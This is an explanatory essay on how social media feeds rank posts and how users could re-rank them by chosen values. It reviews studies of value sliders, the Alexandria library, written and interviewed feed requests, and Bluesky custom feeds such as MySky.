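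In another experiment, described by one of the researchers in *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025), 4,120 people saw posts that varied in how rude or hostile they were. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked people how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in future, and the answers implied that some of the toxic posts had made them worse off. The results were mixed, so a click on a hostile post doesn't show whether the reader valued or regretted reading it.

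Behaviour can also reveal things that a person would not have put in a survey. Brown describes how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. A feed built only from what she said about herself might never have raised the question. But users can also draw false conclusions from recommendations. In one of Brown's invented cases, a progressive Muslim woman sees a lot of conservative religious content because of the neighbourhood she lives in, but assumes it is because she behaves like a conservative. Brown therefore wants users to be told why they are shown particular content, as well as given control over their feeds.

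A feed can use both kinds of evidence. Epstein and colleagues found that people's likes and reposts on X matched their stated values fairly well, so some behaviour is worth keeping as evidence. YouTube and Facebook already ask small samples of users about particular posts and train models to predict how everyone else would answer. These predictions can be weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers.

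### Who should set the values?

Even if engagement were a perfect measure of what people want, a company would still decide what to do with it. Bernstein and colleagues ask whether a single chief executive, with one set of values, should control a platform's public conversation by deciding which values count most. Letting users weight the values themselves would take away some of that power.

Even when users can choose which values their feeds promote, someone still has to choose the list of values, define them and set the defaults. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, for example, let users re-rank their feeds by Schwartz's values, a set the researchers had chosen. Kim and colleagues warn that sliders for a fixed set of values could nudge people toward what the designers think a good feed looks like.

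Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can steer surveys too, by trying different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies demoting a controversial kind of post. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked the question "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Published definitions and weights are at least easier to argue about than the inner workings of a trained model. Bernstein and colleagues hope that explicit controls would let users, researchers and civil society have a say.

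A harder objection to answer is that public conversation is more than a collection of private feeds. A woman who filters out attacks on people like her no longer sees them, but everyone else still can. What one person reads also affects what others see. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks from some of their 742 participants, chosen at random. Those participants wrote less toxic posts than the others did. If this works in reverse, someone who asks for a more combative feed will make other people's feeds a little more combative.

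So there is a case for some common rules on top of individual choice. Bernstein and colleagues admit that writing them is difficult even for misinformation, since a rule that demotes it may also demote posts that part of the population trusts and wants to see.

Milli and colleagues tested a variant of their stated-preference feed that put the less hostile tweet first when a person had rated two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side, and it never overruled anyone's stated preferences. However, the rule depended on ties, which are common on a scale with only three answers. A feed that scores every post on 19 values would produce few ties, so a rule against hostility would sometimes have to put a post above one that the user preferred.

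### One set of weights for everyone

Engagement feeds are already personalised, but X's algorithm personalises only its predictions of what each user will do, not the weight it gives each action. Suppose one user mostly replies to congratulate friends and another mostly to argue with strangers. Only they know which replies they are glad to have written. If each has a 3% chance of replying to a post, that chance adds the same amount to the post's score for both, unless the bonus for mutual followers applies.

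Averages can also hide the people a feed serves badly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Diet videos are harmless to most viewers, but a feed full of them could hurt someone with an eating disorder. That person has a good reason to want a different ranking, even if the existing one suits almost everyone else.

Asking people what they want seems to help, at least when they are asked in an interview. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of interviewed participants preferred the feed built from their answers, 29% preferred the baseline feed and 23% had no preference. Among participants who set up their feeds through a structured manual process, 33% preferred the result and 28% the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. Replacing every engagement feed with a stated-preference feed would also fail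 some users, since more than a quarter preferred the baseline even after an interview.

Many people may not have settled preferences to state. One of the young adults told Kim and colleagues that people might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others, and another thought that many users don't have strong preferences. This is a reason to make settings easy to change and to keep a decent default, especially since few people use the controls they already have, but those who want the choice should still have it.

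### What engagement pays for

Most platforms depend on advertising, so they lose money when people spend less time on them. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds that were close to chronological. According to Cunningham and colleagues, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Hiding toxic posts had a smaller effect. In the browser-extension experiment, people spent about 9% less time on Facebook and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements, as ProMarket reports. They spent some of that time on other sites, such as Reddit, so a platform that hides toxic posts when its rivals don't may lose its users' attention to them.

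The losses may not last, though. Facebook once removed some of the quality scores from the rankings of a random group of users. These people were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube made the opposite kind of change when it demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so they could easily reject one that would have increased use within a few months.

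But in both cases the company decided what counted as quality. A user who turned up achievement or tradition might find the feed more rewarding, or might finish with it sooner. Several platforms at the workshop said that models based on surveys about particular posts had helped them keep users, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. One of the young adults in the study by Kim and colleagues suggested charging for better controls. That could make up for lost advertising revenue, but people who couldn't or wouldn't pay would still get the engagement feed.

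## How is a feed re-ranked by the values a user chooses?

Users can re-rank their feeds without a platform's help, using a browser extension that collects the posts the platform sends and reorders them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built one for X. It gathers a few hundred posts from a person's For You feed, GPT-4o scores each one for Schwartz's 19 values, and the person chooses how much more or less of each value to see. Kolluri and colleagues took a similar approach in Alexandria, which offers 78 values.

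### Nineteen scores, nineteen weights

The person gives each value a weight from −1 (much less of it) to 1 (much more). Values they leave alone keep a weight of 0. Every post has a score from 0 to 6 for each value, and its place in the feed depends on this sum, which has one term for each of the 19 values:

post's total = (weight of caring × caring score) + (weight of tradition × tradition score) + …

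A post's total is the dot product of the weights and the post's value scores. The formula has the same form as X's own, but it adds up the values in a post rather than the user's predicted actions, and the user sets the weights. Posts with equal totals stay in X's order.

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.5 and dominance to −1. Four invented posts would come out like this:

| Post | Caring | Tradition | Dominance | Total |
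|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author teaches a neighbour's children to make her grandmother's dumplings | 5 | 5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| A businessman says he fed the whole town this winter, and it had better remember who is in charge | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The 14:20 bus is late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Winners give orders and losers take them" | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |

The caring and dominance in the businessman's post cancel out, so it ties with the post about the late bus, and whichever X had placed higher comes first. A user who minds his tone less could raise the weight on dominance to −0.5, which would give his post a score of 2.5 and put it ahead of the bus post. A user who strongly dislikes him could lower the weight on caring to 0.5, which would give his post a score of −2.5.

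Only the proportions between the weights affect the order of the feed. Halving all three would halve every post's total and leave the order unchanged. For the same reason, someone who moves only one slider gets the same feed at 0.25 as at 1, though they might reasonably expect a milder effect at 0.25.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also considered a strict list of priorities, in which any amount of a higher-ranked value outweighs any amount of a lower-ranked one. If caring ranked above tradition, a post with 1 point of caring would outrank a post with 6 points of tradition and no caring. They preferred the sum because, in Schwartz's theory, people weigh all their values against one another. Under the sum, the user above would give up one point of caring for anything over two points of tradition.

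### What a sum cannot express

Some preferences don't fit any set of weights. A user might enjoy posts that combine tradition with tolerance, such as a mosque inviting the whole street to break the fast, but prefer a post about a late bus to posts that express only one of those values. The bus post expresses neither value, so it scores 0. To rank posts about tradition alone below it, the user has to give tradition a negative weight, and the same goes for tolerance. But with both weights negative, the mosque's invitation also ranks below the bus post.

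If a user wants posts that combine tradition with another value, equal positive weights would put posts that score high on both at the top, since 5 + 5 is more than any single score. But they would also rank a post with 6 for tradition alone above one with 2 for each value. Multiplying the two scores would solve this, because a post that lacked either value would get 0. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear formulas could capture such preferences, but say they would be harder to interpret. They also cite research suggesting that simple linear trade-offs can stand in for complicated ones, though this preference seems to be an exception.

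The sum also scores each post independently of the rest of the feed. Someone who sets caring to 1 and tradition to 0.5 may want two posts about caring for every one about tradition. But a post that expresses only tradition can total at most 3, so if the pool contains 20 posts that score 4 or more for caring, those posts will fill a feed of 20 and leave out any that express only tradition.

People seem to judge a feed as a whole. The young adults whom Kim and colleagues interviewed weighed its balance and diversity rather than judging posts one at a time, and the researchers recommend controls that work on the whole feed. A ranking system could reduce a value's weight each time it adds a post expressing that value. X already does something similar with authors who post often.

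### Can people recognise a feed ranked by one value?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues first tested the method with one value at a time, in a March 2025 experiment with 141 American users of X. Each person filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers then re-ranked the feed for each of that person's four highest-priority values in turn, setting that value's weight to 1 and all the others to 0.

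In each of four rounds, the participant saw two unlabelled feeds side by side. Both showed 20 posts from the same pool of about 270, one in the re-ranked order and the other in X's order. The participant read a definition of the value and chose the feed that reflected it more. Anyone who got all four right earned an extra 50 cents.

Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of the 564 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. All four trials were answered correctly by 52 participants, whereas guessing would produce about nine. If we assume that people either recognised the feed or guessed, they recognised it in about 52% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest.

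The rate varied a good deal between values:

| Value | Participants | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 4 | 100% | |
| Conformity to rules | 16 | 93.8% | 81–100% |
| Protecting nature | 10 | 90.0% | 60–100% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% | 80–97% |
| Equality and justice | 55 | 89.1% | 82–96% |
| Achievement | 30 | 86.7% | 73–97% |
| Tradition | 17 | 82.4% | 65–100% |
| Societal security | 45 | 75.6% | 62–87% |
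| Self-direction of thought | 84 | 72.6% | 63–81% |
| Hedonism | 39 | 69.2% | 54–82% |
| Stimulation | 18 | 66.7% | 44–89% |
| Resources | 8 | 62.5% | 25–100% |
| Self-direction of action | 71 | 62.0% | 51–73% |
| Interpersonal conformity | 17 | 47.1% | 24–71% |

The perfect result for dominance means little, since four people guessing would all be right one time in sixteen. The pattern is clearer in the larger groups, where people recognised self-transcendence values, such as caring, more often than openness-to-change values, such as stimulation (86.1% and 67.6% on average).

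Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that "caring" is easier to grasp than "self-directed actions". They also point out that X's ranking may already favour openness to change, in which case moving more of it to the top makes less difference. Interpersonal conformity may be hard to spot because people often practise it by leaving things unsaid.

The test was somewhat easier than real use, because the researchers skipped any value that no post in the pool expressed.

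### Adding more sliders

The second experiment, in July 2025, let 250 American users set their own weights. Everyone saw 19 sliders, but the researchers randomly assigned how many each person could move: one, two, three, four, five or all 19. Participants adjusted the sliders and watched the feed change until it suited them. They then had four attempts to tell their own feed from X's, with new posts each time.

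People who moved one slider picked the right feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people who moved more than one. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the feed, they recognised it in about 45% of trials with one slider and 23% with more than one. Accuracy was not clearly lower among participants who could move all 19 sliders, who were right 61.0% of the time.

The researchers' planned analysis, which used the exact number of sliders, found no significant effect. They then made an unplanned comparison between one slider and several. An earlier pilot with 150 people had also shown a large drop after the first slider, so the drop is probably real.

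Moving one slider also gave a slightly lower rate than the 76.1% of the first experiment. This may be partly because the sliders let people turn a value down. If someone lowers only tradition, every post without tradition scores 0 and stays in X's order. The new feed is X's feed with a few posts removed, and if X had put no posts about tradition near the top, the two feeds are identical.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think feeds ranked by several values are harder to recognise because people have to keep more ideas in mind. A smaller check they ran points to another explanation. They asked 69 people to tell their value-ranked feed from a random shuffle of the same posts, instead of from X's feed. Those with one slider were right 71.1% of the time and those with all 19 were right 69.4%, so the drop in accuracy with more sliders almost disappeared.

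Comparing against a shuffled feed should not have helped so much if the main problem were balancing several values at once. Perhaps X's order already resembles what people ask for when they can choose many values, which would make it a harder comparison. The researchers suggest that X's ranking may slightly reflect its users' values. But the check had only 32 people in one group and 37 in the other, too few to settle the matter.

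People with more sliders did not report significantly more effort. Some who could change only two or five values complained that more values mattered to them, and some who had all 19 sliders felt there were too many.

### What people asked for

The 47 participants who could move every slider provide the best evidence of what users want from such a feed. The weights they chose correlated moderately with their answers to the values survey, averaging 0.39, and the correlation was positive for 93.6% of them. They also tended not to turn up values together that conflict in Schwartz's circle.

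But a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in someone's weights. To find out what else influenced the weights, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 13 other people, mostly of student age, to think aloud while they used the sliders. Many had topics in mind as they did so. One turned up the achievement slider to get more posts about AI, and found that this also moved a motivational speaker they liked up the feed. Another, interested in research on fairness in computer science, turned up responsibility and equality.

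One participant cared about protecting nature but lowered its weight because they expected people on Twitter to "amplify the worst part of it". A feed weighted by their survey answers would have shown them the posts they were trying to avoid. A survey is therefore a reasonable way to set the initial weights, but people still need to be able to change them.

The sliders produced feeds in a very different order from X's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two with Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that both feeds put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. The average over 188 feeds was 0.06, which means about 53% of pairs were in the same order in both feeds. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

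The researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see, which goes further than the evidence. Random weights would also produce a tau near zero, and so would a classifier that made enough mistakes. X had already selected these posts from a much larger inventory. If it had picked a few hundred posts that all suited a user's values and then sorted them by how likely the user was to like them, the tau could be close to zero even though the user was getting roughly what they wanted. The result does show that the sliders change a feed a great deal.

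### Why almost every value became stronger

Nearly every value rose in the re-ranked feeds, not only the ones people turned up. The table shows the change for Schwartz's four groups, using the same measure of value strength by which hedonism and stimulation were dominant in X's feeds. The last column gives the change in average points per post, on the scale from 0 to 6.

| Group | Change in value strength | Points per post |
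|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +4.47 | +0.63 |
| Openness to change | +3.83 | +0.54 |
| Conservation | +1.31 | +0.19 |
| Self-enhancement | +1.27 | +0.18 |

The differences between groups reflect what people asked for, mostly posts about the welfare of others and about independence, novelty or pleasure. The overall rise comes from the formula, in which a post with no values always scores 0 and each value with a positive weight can only add to a post's total. Posts that express many values therefore tend to rank higher.

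Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and ten other values a weight of 0.25 each. A post about cooking for a sick neighbour scores 5 for caring and 0 for everything else, for a weighted total of 5. A politician's speech scores 1 for caring and 2 for each of the other ten values, for a weighted total of 6, so it ranks first even though caring is the user's highest priority.

A value can also become more common in the feed because it appears in the same posts as a value the user has turned up. Dependability often appears alongside caring, so a user who turns up only caring will see more of both. This can happen even with a value the user has turned down. If the weights are 1 for caring and −0.25 for dominance, the post about the businessman who fed the town, which expresses both, scores 3.75 and probably ends up near the top.

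Turning a value down usually does less than turning one up. Most posts score 0 for any given value, so a negative weight affects few of them, while a positive weight can fill the top 20 places with posts that express the value, chosen from a pool of about 210. The feed nearly always has posts to promote, since 94.4% of the 212,663 posts in the second experiment expressed at least one value.

Dividing each post's total by the sum of its 19 scores would stop long, earnest posts from ranking high just because their scores add up to more. But a post that expresses a little caring and no other value would then tie with one devoted to caring. The right choice depends on what people want from the app. One think-aloud participant used Twitter for "unserious purposes" and would have preferred the sliders on Instagram. A formula that favors long, earnest posts would suit that person badly, whatever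 their values.

### A library of 78 values

Alexandria, whose final version Kolluri and colleagues published in May 2026, starts from the idea that no single list of values suits everyone. It draws on six:

- Milton Rokeach's Value Survey, a classic list of life goals and personal qualities
- Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs
- Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture
- a list of values for recommender systems, compiled with the help of about 40 specialists
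- a list of what Reddit users value in their communities
- a list of the ways in which people respond to tourism boards on Weibo, a Chinese social network

Together the lists contain about 145 values. Two researchers removed those that did not describe a post's content, such as control over the recommender system, and those that nobody could judge from a single post, such as the diversity of a feed. They also removed values that depended too much on the individual, such as "personal preferences", which left 111. The Reddit list lost the most, falling from 29 values to 9, because many of its entries, such as the community's size, concern the community as a whole.

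The researchers then rewrote some definitions to remove references to particular platforms. For example, the Weibo list defined caring for others in terms of replies to posts by tourism boards. The new definition is that users express concern for other people's health and happiness.

To find duplicates, the researchers collected about 480 posts from each of 100 users' feeds and had the model label a sample of them for all 111 values. When two values tended to appear in the same posts, with a correlation of at least 0.6, the researchers kept only the first. For example, they kept "cheerful" and dropped "happiness." The final library has 78 values, and fewer than 3% of the posts contained none of them.

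Kolluri and colleagues recognise that two values can appear together without meaning the same thing. If posts about courage on X were nearly always about national security, the procedure would merge the two values, and a user who admired brave whistleblowers could no longer choose courage without also choosing national security. Raising the threshold for merging would keep more values separate but make the list longer.

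The appendix lists accuracy as an example of a value the researchers dropped because it requires fact-checking beyond the post. Yet accuracy is among the 78 values in the library, and 39% of the people who had the full list turned it up in their feeds. A model that sees only the post can judge whether it looks factual, perhaps because it has figures and a source, but a well-made hoax can have those too.

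### Re-ranking X while the user waits

Alexandria is a Chrome extension that re-ranks posts on X itself, whereas Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed people re-ranked posts on a separate website. When the user opens the For You feed, the extension scrolls through it in the background and collects about 70 posts. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, rates each post 0, 1 or 2 for each value the user has chosen, and the extension sorts the posts by the same kind of weighted sum. This takes five to ten seconds, much of it spent waiting for X to send enough posts. The process repeats when the user scrolls further or changes a weight.

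Since few people would read 78 definitions before starting, the extension first asks about five varied values, including "a world at peace" and "collectivism". It then suggests ten more that resemble the ones the user liked. The whole list remains available, with a slider for each value.

The extension sends posts to OpenAI without their authors' consent, including any posts from private accounts. It also doesn't work in X's phone app, which doesn't normally let outside software change the feed.

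### What people did with the library

Kolluri and colleagues first interviewed 12 people as they tried Alexandria. Each began with one of the six lists, not knowing about the full library they would receive next. Ten of the 12 preferred the library. They liked being able to choose more precisely, and some found values in it that seemed more concrete. One person noticed a lot of politics in their re-ranked feed, worked out which of their choices might have caused it, and changed them. But everyone used the full library second, when they already knew how the extension worked, which may have made it seem better.

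The second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning 257 people to either the full library or one of the six lists. They spent ten minutes adjusting their feeds and re-ranked them about seven times on average. Some of the most popular values in the full library had little to do with moral priorities. On average, people gave the highest weights to "cheerful" (0.47) and "adding humor" (0.45). They also raised the weights for usefulness and quality of content, and lowered those for spam (−0.33), adherence to norms (−0.30) and restraint (−0.25).

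The averages don't show how sharply people disagreed about some values. Among the 44 people with the full library, 39% turned up "a world at peace" and 41% turned it down. Those who turned it down may have expected the setting to bring them news about wars.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that people need a large library because 31.8% of users chose even the least popular value, "committing". That is weaker evidence given that the average person with the full library set weights for 49% of it, or about 38 values. In ten minutes, that allows roughly 16 seconds per value, even with no time spent looking at the feed, so some people probably just worked their way down the list.

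The choice of opening questions also seems to have mattered, since all five values from the first screen were among the eight that people used most. The researchers mention that onboarding may influence which values people explore, and a platform could exploit this by asking first about a value it wanted to promote.

Comparing the weights that people gave the same value in the two conditions gives better evidence for the library. Eighteen weights differed significantly, and 17 of these were closer to zero with the full library. The weight for equality, for example, fell from 0.50 to 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues think people without the full library used equality as a rough substitute for more exact values, such as tolerance or compassion. That is plausible, but only the people with the full library answered the opening questions, which could also have affected their weights. About four of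 the 78 values tested would differ significantly by chance, but chance would not make 17 of 18 differ in the same direction.

The researchers also asked people which values they could not find. Of 84 answers from people who had a single list, 55 named something in the full library. The library still lacked some values, including great wealth, which Schwartz's much shorter list covers under "resources".

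### Nineteen values or seventy-eight?

Nobody has yet compared the two approaches directly, since Schwartz's list was not one of the six in Alexandria.

| | Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | Kolluri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 19, from one theory | 78, from six lists |
| Score for each value in a post | 0 to 6 | 0 to 2 |
| Posts available for each ranking | about 210 to 270 | about 70 |
| Shows which values conflict | Yes | No |
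| Who tried to recognise the feeds | People | Language models |

An interface could use Schwartz's circle to warn a user who turns up both achievement and humility that few posts will satisfy both. The formula adds the 19 terms in the same way whether the values are neighbours or opposites on the circle, so users benefit from the circle only if designers build such warnings.

A short list also makes it easier to compare users and audit feeds, because everyone's weights refer to the same 19 values. But it leaves out much of what people chose in Alexandria. None of Schwartz's values covers whether a post is useful, well made or free of spam. A user who turns up hedonism to see jokes will also see posts about holidays and restaurant meals.

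The larger library handles such requests better, but it mixes values with topics, tone and quality. Kolluri and colleagues worry that if it grows further, its entries could become ordinary topic filters. They also imagine a "marketplace of values", where communities write definitions that others can adopt, and ask who would review the submissions and decide which ones to merge.

For most people, a few broad sliders with a searchable library behind them would probably work better than either list alone. The recognition results suggest only that people will find it harder to check what a feed is doing once they have asked for more than one value. They don't support offering just one slider, since the recognition rate hardly fell between two sliders and 19.

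### Recognising a feed and wanting it

Whether people can tell their own feed from X's is a sensible first test, because if they can't, the sliders have no noticeable effect. But a feed of 20 charity appeals would be easy to recognize as a feed about caring, and hardly anyone would want to read it. A feed with four or five well-chosen posts about caring, mixed in with football and jokes, might suit people much better and still fail the test.

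Jahanbakhsh and colleagues accept that recognizability does not capture every kind of alignment. Their experiments measured whether people could identify their feeds and how hard the controls were to use, but not whether people would choose to keep the re-ranked feed. Kolluri and colleagues asked their 12 interviewees about satisfaction, but tested recognition with three language models. Given the user's weights and two feeds, the models picked the right feed 71.3% of the time on average, with GPT-4o at 76.0% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 61.0%. Some of this success may come from shared mistakes, since a model closely related to GPT-4o had scored the posts.

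Everyone in these studies lived in the United States and used the controls in a single session. People elsewhere may read the value names differently or have other priorities, and the classifiers may score their posts less accurately. People who enjoy the controls at first may also come to find them a chore, or may set their weights once and forget them.

Both extensions can only rearrange posts that X has already selected, largely for engagement. For this reason, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose not to add engagement to their formula. A platform could apply the user's weights earlier, when it picks a few thousand candidates from everything on the site. That would help people whose values rarely appear in their feeds, and give the weights far more influence over what users see.

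The user's weights may eventually affect which posts X selects. Someone who increases the weight on caring will see more posts about it and will probably like some of them. Because X's algorithm learns from likes, it might then start supplying more such posts itself. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise this possibility, but testing it would require following people for weeks rather than for one session.

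## What controls do people have over their feeds, and do they use them?

Sliders for Schwartz's values and Alexandria's library of values are research prototypes that several hundred people have tried in experiments. Everyone else has only the controls their platform offers, usually a button for rejecting posts, a list of topics or a box for typing requests. Bluesky, a network that resembles X but has only about a million daily users, also lets people replace the company's algorithm with one that somebody else wrote.

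With most of these controls, being more precise takes more effort. Tapping a button takes no thought, but the system has to infer what was wrong with the post. People could explain exactly what they want in a page of instructions, but few will write one.

### What a tap leaves out

X lowers a post's score when its ranking model predicts that the user might tap "not interested". At the late November 2026 weight of −55.72, a 1% chance of a tap lowers the score by 0.56, about four fifths of what a like predicted with 100% probability would add. The button can have a large effect, but the model has to infer what the user objected to. Someone who taps it under an angry post about a local election may dislike the anger, the author or politics in general.

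In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) watched ten people run into this problem. They built a version of the Bluesky app with controls inside the feed, and each person tried three sets of controls in a session of about 75 minutes. Everyone started with buttons under each post, such as "prefer" and "rarely show", then tried two richer versions in varying order. One added keyword and author filters, plain-language requests and a visible list of the user's preferences. The other also had numerical weights, clickable topics inside each post and explanations of the ranking.

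With only the buttons, eight of the ten people reacted at least once to something other than a post's topic. One person marked down posts in a language they couldn't read, and the software inferred that they disliked art and design. Another marked down a post because they didn't trust its source.

Keyword filters caused different problems. One person who asked for academic papers got a filter for the word "academic", which announcements of papers rarely contain. Another excluded a dietary term and emptied their feed. A keyword filter for a value would also miss relevant posts, since a post about feeding a neighbour's children may not contain the word "caring".

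The clickable topics helped most. One participant saw that a post was tagged with both Elon Musk and podcasts, and could ask for more of one and less of the other. Partly for this reason, people did not always find the richer controls more tiring. Four of the ten participants said a simpler version took more effort because they had to keep correcting its mistakes. But five agreed that the fullest version interfered with reading, while one said the same of the buttons.

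People disagreed most about the numerical weights. One participant had no idea what number to choose and thought the system should decide. Another missed the weights when they were gone, because pressing plus or minus was easier than finding the right term: "Coming up with a word feels like a lot more pressure." If that difference is common, value sliders will suit some people and written requests others.

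None of the versions let people control the overall mix of their feeds, although six of the ten participants wanted more variety or balance. One liked the idea of an algorithm that ignored them about 10% of the time. The group was small, and eight worked or studied in science or engineering, so the results are more useful for identifying problems to expect than for estimating how common those problems are.

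### Describing a feed in words

*Bonsai* (2025) describes a Bluesky tool that builds a feed from a user's written request, such as one for posts about college basketball. GPT-4o suggests accounts, searches and existing feeds to draw on, and turns the request into lists of what to show and what to limit. The user can edit the sources and the lists. GPT-4o then scores each post from 0 to 10 against the lists, and the system drops any post that scores 0. The user also chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the ranking.

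Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for an average of 12 days and built 36 feeds. Annotators who checked posts from 14 of these feeds judged 70% of the posts relevant and thought 7% should have been excluded.

One participant enjoyed being able to like or reply to posts in Bonsai without worrying about being shown more like them. On X, replying to a post in anger may bring more posts like it. Bonsai tailors the feed using only the user's written instructions, although its popularity score still counts other people's likes, replies and reposts.

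The instructions were hard to write. One participant found describing their sense of humour "pretty hard to do". Others knew what they wanted but didn't like putting it in writing. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when the people living through it couldn't tune it out. Another said that their ordinary feed was also an echo chamber, but that writing the rules for one themselves felt bad. People may be ashamed to ask for a feed that they would accept from an algorithm, which is another reason stated and revealed preferences can differ.

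The participants also differed in how much work they were willing to do. Four put in extra effort and thought it was worthwhile. One spent five minutes adding particular accounts and said this had sharpened the feed dramatically. Five made few changes because their first feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and abandoned it or built a different one. Some had asked for things Bonsai couldn't do, such as finding people who lived nearby. A co-author told Princeton Engineering that people felt liberated from the algorithm, but that being intentional sometimes took more mental effort.

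Bluesky is testing its own similar product, Attie. According to Slashdot's *Bluesky's Newest Product*, users describe the posts they want and a coding agent builds the feed. One example request on Attie's website is for electronic music from people in the user's network. MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* reports that Bluesky's existing users were not keen. In September 2026 Attie was apparently still in beta and separate from the main app, so most Bluesky users would not come across it.

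### Answering an interviewer's questions

People often leave out something important when they describe the feed they want. In the *Social Media Feed Elicitation* experiment, one sports fan asked for scores, injury reports and trade rumours, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. An interviewer, played by a language model, then asked which leagues they meant. The fan named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, and liked the new feed much more.

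All 400 participants, who lived in the United States, first described a feed without help. About half were then interviewed about the feed's purpose, its topics and qualities such as tone. The others wrote a second description after reading a short list of the same things to consider. The system built a feed from each person's two descriptions, using a fixed collection of 20,000 Bluesky posts, and participants rated the top 20 posts in each.

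Nearly half of the people interviewed preferred the feed based on their interview, but its posts were only modestly better. They liked 56% of them, compared with 50% in the feed based on their first description, and disliked 22% instead of 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. The written list of things to think about made no clear difference, so being asked questions seems to have helped more than being given the list.

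People who had been interviewed also rated the feed from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. The researchers suggest that the interview made people more exacting. If so, interviewing users could improve their feeds but also make the users harder to please.

Some interviews produced feeds that were too narrow. Participants complained of repetition, and one who had asked for Star Wars posts got more of them in a feed made without the interview. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 posts are about Star Wars, a fifth of those are funny, and a quarter of the funny ones avoid spoilers. A fan who asks for funny Star Wars posts without spoilers is left with 10, which fill only half the feed, and the system has to fill the rest with something else. An interviewer with access to the available posts might warn the fan about this before adding another requirement.

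Interviews took longer than writing but didn't require more mental effort, and people found them slightly less frustrating. However, participants were paid for a session of about 40 minutes, and they might have been less patient if they had to finish an interview before seeing their feed.

### Choosing somebody else's algorithm

Someone who doesn't want to design a feed can pick one that another person has made. Researchers use "middleware" to mean independent software that ranks or filters a platform's posts for the user. In principle, a civil rights group could offer a feed that reflected its priorities, or a parents' group could offer a family-friendly one. Users would choose whose judgement to trust instead of weighing 19 values themselves.

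Bluesky introduced custom feeds in 2023 and let users replace its default feed with any of them (Bluesky, *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds*, 2023). When someone opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends that person's identifier to the feed maker's server, which returns an ordered list of posts. Greenwood and Garg, who run a feed of academic papers, write in *Paper Skygest* (2026) that Bluesky places no limits on what the list contains. Unlike a browser extension on X, a custom feed can therefore draw on posts that the platform's own algorithm would never show.

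For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 people who make feeds and two who build tools for them, and collected data on 88,302 feeds in January 2026. Nearly all the makers they interviewed selected posts by keyword or hashtag, and some did not fully understand their own filters. A few feeds pursued something like a value, such as an art feed that shows only work by people with few followers so that newcomers get some attention.

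Most of the feed makers were unpaid hobbyists. One developer's tool hosted thousands of feeds, and donations no longer covered its server costs. One of the largest news feeds earned its maker only about $2,000 to $3,000 from ads in a year. The makers also know less about their readers than Bluesky, whose own Discover feed can use data on clicks and views. The company has begun to share some of this data, which helps the few makers with the skills to use it.

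A good personalised feed can be cheap to run. Willison (2026) describes one that runs on a gaming PC in its maker's living room for $30 a month. It works out what users want from their behaviour, by finding people who like the same posts and showing what else those people have liked. As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their study, it became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky, where tens of thousands of alternatives were available.

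### MySky's sliders

MySky, a Bluesky feed by the researchers Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, adds controls to this kind of algorithm. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes a settings panel that follows the steps of the ranking. The first sliders set the share of posts that comes from each source, and raising one share lowers the others. In the article's example, 30% come from followed accounts, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from popular posts across the network.

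Other sliders control how the posts are ranked. One sets how much predicted engagement counts, another sets how much a post's constructiveness counts, and a third controls politics. The system also lowers the ranking of repeated authors and topics. AT Protocol's *MySky* lists signs of a constructive post, including reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity, respect and an effort to communicate across differences. The post need not be polite, and *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) points out that anger can be constructive.

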